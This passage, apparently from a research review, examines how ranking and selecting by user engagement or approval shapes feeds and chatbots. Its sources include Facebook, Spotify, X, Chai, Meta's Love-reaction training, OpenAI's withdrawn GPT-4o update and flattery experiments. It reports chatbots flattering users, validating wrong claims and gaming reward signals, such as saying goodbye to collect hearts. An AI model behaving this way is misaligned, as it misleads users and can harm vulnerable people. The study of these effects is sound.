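Epstein and colleagues found signs of this on X. The posts that users liked or reposted tended to match their stated values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they dislike, the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, and they reply to those too.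 They have not tested this causally. The correlations for replies rest on roughly 65 replies, about 7% of the 961 actions in their data on individual behaviour.

On a press call in November 2018, Facebook (2018) described a more general problem with engagement. It said that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, and that this seems to hold wherever the company sets the rules. In a note the same day, Mark Zuckerberg added that people engage more with such posts even when they later say they didn't like them (copy preserved in the files of the Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). He reported the same pattern for revealing photographs and for offensive posts that fall short of hate speech.

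If this is true, and a threshold filter removes posts that break the rules before an engagement ranker orders the rest, the ranker will favour posts just inside the limit. The table shows how much this matters if severity is scored from 0 to 1, posts are spread evenly over that scale, and engagement rises with severity. It compares an average post that passes the filter with the one the ranker puts first out of 16.

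| Filter removes posts above | Average severity, random post | Average severity, top-ranked post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

A stricter filter helps, but the top post stays close to the limit. With the ranker, users see posts about as severe under a limit of 0.4 as they would under a limit of 0.8 without it. The example is extreme, since severity explains only part of real engagement.

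The ranker also makes the filter's mistakes more harmful. Zuckerberg wrote in his note that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. A post that the filter wrongly let through would be more engaging than the legitimate posts around it, so the ranker would push it towards the top.

Zuckerberg therefore argued that moving the line would leave the incentive in place. He proposed training a model to detect borderline posts and showing each post less the closer it came to the line. In the example, a penalty that grows faster than engagement would reverse the ranker's order and put the mildest posts first. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still publishes guidelines on making problematic or low-quality posts less visible, and updated them in July 2025.

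YouTube disputes the premise that borderline videos are more engaging on average, saying it has seen no evidence for it. It says flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than videos that say the Earth is round. It also reports that when it demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits.

The two companies may both be right, because they measured different things. Facebook's "engagement" probably included comments and shares, which a provocative post can attract from people who dislike it, whereas an annoyed viewer can stop watching a video. YouTube's comparison of average views is weak evidence, because it had been demoting borderline videos, which would reduce their views. The watch-time result is better evidence, because it compares the platform with and without the demotion. Neither company published the underlying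 data, and both were answering critics.

LaMDA also removed replies that fell below a safety threshold and ranked the rest, but not by engagement, so Facebook's finding doesn't apply to it directly. However, any ranker whose scores rise towards a filter's limit will tend to favour responses just inside that limit. If a reward model favours detailed answers, and a safety filter blocks answers on dangerous subjects once they become too detailed, best-of-N sampling will tend to return the most detailed answer that passes. A developer could check for this by plotting reward scores against safety scores for the responses that pass the filter.

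### Variety on Spotify and Twitter

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) report a randomised experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries, none of whom had played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, all had a shelf of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts from each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same sex, age group and country.

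Personalised suggestions increased podcast listening by 28.9%, from a low base. The gain came from a 36% rise in the number of people who tried at least one podcast, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

To measure variety for each listener, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy,

−Σ s_c × ln(s_c)

where s_c is the share of a person's listening in category c. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69. Among people who played any podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. This comparison isn't strictly causal, because the personalised shelf attracted people who would otherwise not have listened at all, and they may have had narrower interests. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and entropy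 fell for them too.

They acknowledge a weakness in the measure. A podcast can belong to several categories, and its plays count equally towards each. One of their examples, *World's Best Parents*, has four, so a person who plays only one episode of it scores 1.39, twice as much as someone who plays one comedy podcast and one sports podcast. If the neural network tended to suggest podcasts with fewer categories, entropy would have fallen even without people's listening becoming narrower.

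Variety across listeners, however, increased. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories differed from the average rose by 6%, and listening was spread more evenly over the top 1,000 podcasts. Holtz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender maintained or increased individual variety but reduced variety across users.

The control group probably explains much of the Spotify result. Its members saw the same ten podcasts as everyone else in their demographic group, so giving each person their own list was almost certain to make their listening differ more. A standard reward model isn't personalised, so it resembles Spotify's popularity list more than its neural network. The experiment suggests that personalising the reward model would make answers vary more across users but could narrow what each user gets.

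However, a ranker that adjusts to each user can still show everyone the same few sources if nearly everyone reacts to them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) reanalysed the Twitter audit's data by account, using 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants. Exposure was more concentrated on a few accounts in the personalised feeds, with a concentration index of 0.46, compared with 0.24 in the chronological feeds. Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's personalised feeds. Left-leaning and right-leaning users also had more accounts in common in their personalised feeds. The algorithm fed more visibility to accounts that posted agitating content and to accounts that Musk replied to or reposted.

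Neither study shows a feedback loop. Spotify fixed each person's suggestions before the experiment and hid the shelf once that person had played or followed a podcast, so the recommender never learned from the results. People in the personalised group did listen to slightly less varied podcasts in other parts of the app, which hints at a change in what they looked for. But the effects shrank quickly or vanished over the following months. Two weeks of suggestions apparently didn't change tastes for long, although the groups would also have become more alike because Spotify removed the shelf and later gave everyone the personalised version.

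### Do ranked feeds change attitudes?

A feed could show more angry posts without changing users' opinions. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Milli and colleagues, Guess and colleagues (2023) measured political attitudes up to three months after the start and found no significant effect on polarisation. The political content of the feeds had changed substantially, and people used the platforms less. Studies of YouTube have also found little evidence that its recommendations trap people in filter bubbles.

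Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that such experiments show only what happens when people who have used the algorithm for years lose it, which may differ from what happened when they first got it. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

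Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on current issues. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 41% viewed Ukraine's president negatively, compared with 20% and 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change measurably. Among people who already used the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. This group was three times as large as the first, so a small sample can't explain the null result.

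Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more conservative content, and 12% of the people who switched to it followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. People keep following these accounts after they turn the algorithm off, so their chronological feed includes posts from accounts that the algorithm led them to.

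Some of the raw figures fit this explanation. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, the newcomers viewed Ukraine's president almost the same way as people who had been on it all along, 41% of whom also viewed him negatively. But users had chosen their original feeds themselves, so random assignment makes comparisons reliable only within each original-feed group. The quarter who had picked the chronological feed may have been easier to influence.

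If the explanation is right, these users went through part of a feedback loop, in which the system's selections changed whom they followed and those choices determined which posts it could show them later. The chronological feed in the Twitter audit would also not be a neutral baseline, since the algorithm would already have influenced whom the participants followed. The audit may therefore understate how much the algorithm changed what people saw.

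Piccardi and colleagues changed the order of posts within X's ranked feed instead of replacing the whole feed. They used a browser extension to move posts with anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down, and Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected how people felt about the opposing party. Switching feeds changes many things at once, and their effects could offset one another, whereas this experiment changed the prominence of one kind of post. Milli and colleagues add that moving hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts, so the platform seems to have lost little engagement from that improvement.

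## Evidence from deployed chatbots and their users

Chatbot companies also run randomised experiments on their users but publish few of them. The closest match to a recommender comes from Chai, whose app lets people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In 2023 the company described using a reward model, trained on users' behaviour, to choose each reply while the user waited.

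### Chai's selection for longer conversations

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and a smaller reward model picked the one it scored as most engaging.

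The labels came from 50 million logged conversation excerpts. For the main label, the team counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages. With that number set to two, a conversation with ten replies yields eight labeled engaging and two labeled not engaging, whatever the user's reason for stopping. For another label, the team counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. The team also tried ratings of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

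In tests on randomly assigned groups of users, selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A separate test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
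| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of Chai's three reward models, the one whose label produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest extra users. Chai would have chosen that model if it had judged them by conversation length alone. Two measures of engagement can rank systems differently, as YouTube also found when it replaced clicks with watch time.

Neither measure shows whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and come back. That is plausible for an entertainment app, but a lonely person who can't stop using the app will do the same. The star ratings were the closest measure of stated preference, but they carried little information because 84% of rated replies got all four stars. Selecting replies likely to get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of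 error. The paper doesn't report whether selecting for longer conversations raised or lowered the ratings, which would have helped to show whether the engagement-proxy failure had recurred.

For the same reason, the tests couldn't have detected overoptimisation. Raising the number of candidates from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, with no sign of a peak, but conversation length was also what the reward model had learned to increase. The laboratory tests found a peak only because they had a second measure of quality. Chai kept to four candidates for a practical reason: more candidates cost more, and each second of extra waiting shortened conversations by about 3%. (The paper came out with a few figures still marked "X", including the margin of error on that 13.6%, so its smaller results need some caution.)

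Chai's experiments also don't demonstrate a feedback loop, because the published tests compared systems that were already trained. The company planned to retrain the language model and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations, which would have created a loop.

### Training on Love reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's AI assistant can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, but only about 0.1% of replies get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it correlated with user retention. A user whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

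Researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They then used it, together with reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter language model. At each step, the language model wrote four candidate responses and learned from the selected one. This best-of-4 selection happened only during training, so neither users nor a scorer chose among four replies in the finished chatbot.

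Meta tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in the weight on the Love score.

| Weight on the Love score | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the largest increase was from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow because it assumes independent prompts, but many came from the same people.

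The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also said goodbye too often, with endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The version with the highest weight might respond to gibberish by wishing the user a fantastic day, then do the same after the next line of gibberish. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

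The cause was that people often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" in the logs were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model could not separate the effect of the goodbye itself from the effect of its timing. Search engines have the same problem with a result that always appears first. Chai's main label would have had the opposite effect, because it penalises whatever comes just before the user leaves. Two signals of engagement can therefore push a chatbot in opposite directions, and a developer can't predict the direction just from knowing that a signal measures engagement.

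The Love score also penalised some valid refusals, since users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to offset the penalty. Safety scores still fell by similar amounts in both Love-trained versions.

Before anyone trained on it, the Love score looked like an excellent measure. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users gave. It continued to predict correctly that hearts would increase, but it couldn't predict what the chatbot would do to get them.

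This is good evidence that the engagement-proxy failure can recur in training, because a developer optimised a signal from users' own behaviour and the result was worse by another measure. Two things weaken the evidence. First, helpfulness was a reward model's estimate, and nobody asked the users in the live test whether they were getting worse help. Second, Han and colleagues point out that any extra objective takes up some of a limited training effort. A control version trained with an unrelated reward of equal weight would show how much of the 16% came from that alone.

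The result doesn't apply directly to selection at reply time, which has a limit that training lacks. If the Love score had instead picked among four replies from the baseline chatbot, it could have raised the rate of "bye" to at most 2.9%, four times its starting rate, however strongly it favoured goodbyes. The observed 2.8% is just under that limit, so it doesn't show that training went further than reply-time selection could have.

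### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become flattering and too ready to validate users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

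OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

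*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on live users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, but OpenAI chose it because of its performance figures.

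Users' approval therefore influenced the outcome twice, first as one of the rewards in training and then as a factor in choosing which finished version to release. The second step is also a form of best-of-N, with whole models as the candidates and return visits as part of the score. Such a live test is a poor check on a model trained to please, because both steps reward much the same thing. The testers' judgement was more independent, which is probably why they noticed what the figures didn't show.

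### What one incident can establish

This one episode is enough to prove that a chatbot can do well on users' ratings and return visits and still be bad enough, by its maker's own standards, to withdraw. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. The company wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside OpenAI concluded more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. To establish this, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions, and its account describes no such comparison.

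Two facts also suggest that the new signal may not have been the only cause. The March version that OpenAI restored was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had become too sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, describes learning from thumbs ratings as part of how it usually shapes its models, so earlier versions may have had a milder form of the same problem.

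Company accounts like these are useful evidence. Only OpenAI knows its training recipe, and it had little to gain by admitting that it overruled its own testers. But it was answering public criticism, and it gave no figures for the live tests, so outsiders can't tell by how much HH won. Chai and Meta published randomised comparisons with numbers, which are much stronger evidence about the outcomes they measured, though the companies chose those outcomes themselves.

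Reports of harm to individuals can reveal dangers that no one had tested for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway, or whether a reward signal was responsible. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a developer can't treat extra use as a sign of benefit.

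OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when live tests look good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says return visits show that the product is useful.

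OpenAI remained concerned about personal advice after the update. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarises a *New York Times* report from November 2026 about an internal document. Users sought life advice in about 15% of conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the relationship advice could inflame emotions. These figures show how many conversations could be affected if approval is a bad guide to good advice, but they don't show which reward signals OpenAI now uses.

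### Do people prefer flattery?

Experiments that assign people to either a flattering chatbot or a franker one can avoid the uncertainty about causes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who got endorsement felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

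In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them in the wrong. The effects on judgement were larger. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its influence on them.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so part of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In that study, 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The flattering one accounted for 54.6% of the choices, compared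 with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the chatbots every other day or used no chatbot. The flattered group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory, so the result needs replication. It is still rare evidence of a harm that appears over weeks, which ratings of single replies could not capture.

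Most chatbots may already flatter users enough to gain all the approval that flattery can bring. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They enjoyed a validating chatbot more but felt they had learned more from a challenging one. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the validating one.

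Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found the same pattern with four versions of one model. They first measured how often each version gave accurate answers while a simulated user kept pushing back. The version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the ordinary one 59.6%, and the most flattering one 8.7%. About 400 people then used the four versions, half to discuss policy and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but gave the flattering versions no higher ratings than the ordinary one.

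If that result holds generally, training on approval would push a frank chatbot towards ordinary levels of agreement, and the pressure would then fade. A cautious developer might not rely on it fading completely, because each version had only about 50 users per task. A slight preference for extra flattery could easily have gone unnoticed, and best-of-N can turn a slight difference in scores into a consistent choice.

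The harm also varied with the task. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails or in how often people changed their opinions. A writer can check a chatbot's feedback against the draft, whereas someone describing a quarrel gives the chatbot only one side.

These findings complicate the usual remedy for an engagement proxy, which is to ask people what they want. In the Twitter audit, readers said they didn't want the political posts the ranker had picked, but flattered users say they are satisfied, so flattery would score well in a survey taken right after the conversation. Asking users what they had learned, as Hall and Hart did, gives a different answer from asking what they enjoyed. None of these experiments used a reward model to select replies, so they show only one step of the mechanism, which is that users would reward flattery if a developer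 gave their reactions enough weight.

### Tracing agreement to its source

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for that step in the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. They counted agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction. An automated grader, which matched people's verdicts about 92% of the time, rated how agreeable each response was. Each gap below is the share of comparisons where the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share where it was less agreeable.

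| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a comparison website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't simply teach models to flatter. But real users judging answers to their own questions had the strongest preference for being told they were right when they were wrong, which fits OpenAI's suspicion about thumbs ratings. The three datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so who was choosing may not fully explain the contrast.

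A weak preference in the data can still matter after selection. In the laboratory test of sycophancy, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing scored higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the human comparisons, so they can't say how much training would widen these gaps. They did train models using an automated judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they wrote one set of grading rules that emphasised the value and another that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the rules that emphasised the values and 36.9% under the rules that emphasised their opposites, a gap that had grown steadily during training. They had picked these values because a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement, but values picked at random had effects in both directions.

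Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. This was the largest effect, and it involved no scoring. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation between the profile and the question weakened the effect. The profiles were invented, so the 7-point average doesn't measure how much agreement rises for real users.

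A chatbot may flatter a user because the model is responding to information about the user, with no scorer choosing among its replies. Flattery alone is therefore not evidence that a recommender's failure has recurred. Personalising replies to restore variety could also lead to flattery, because the model may infer from a user's profile what that person would like to hear.

### A favourable case on YouTube

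Selecting outputs by users' reactions can also work well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, used this method on YouTube to suggest new interests to people who watch short videos. One language model took two topics that a user had watched and proposed a topic the user hadn't tried. A second model scored the proposals after being trained on how other users with similar histories had reacted to such proposals. The system generated five times as many proposals as it needed and kept the highest-scoring ones. An ordinary recommender then chose videos within the selected topics.

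In live tests, people watched more of the recommended videos to the end and engaged with a wider range of topics than when the novelty model worked alone. The share of videos on topics new to the user fell slightly but remained higher than under any other recommender on the platform that the team compared. The test shows that selection needn't reduce variety. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a gain in both satisfaction and variety, but by "satisfaction" they mean watching behaviour and numbers of active users, which don't establish whether viewers were glad of the extra watching.

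Before settling on this design, the team tried training the novelty model directly by reinforcement learning, with a reward model based on users' preferences. After 5,000 steps, the share of proposals in the correct format had dropped from over 99% to 2%, and the model kept proposing words that earned high rewards, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys". Choosing among proposals from the model without this training avoided the problem. That model had never been rewarded for proposing such words, and keeping one proposal in five can make a topic at most five times as common as it was among the model's proposals.

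The scorer could still be overtrained. Its accuracy on held-out data levelled off at 50,000 training steps, and a version trained for 100,000 steps did worse with live users than one trained for 50,000. Its training data also had the usual gap, since it covered only reactions to topics that the novelty model had already proposed, and the team discarded pairings with little feedback. Gains were larger among the most active users, who had supplied more of the training data.

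Several features of this system made selection safer than it would be in a chatbot. The novelty model was designed to propose something unfamiliar, so the candidates were already varied before they were scored. Each score drew on many people's reactions to the same topic, whereas a chatbot's reply is often unique. The worst possible outcome was a dull video, which the viewer could skip.
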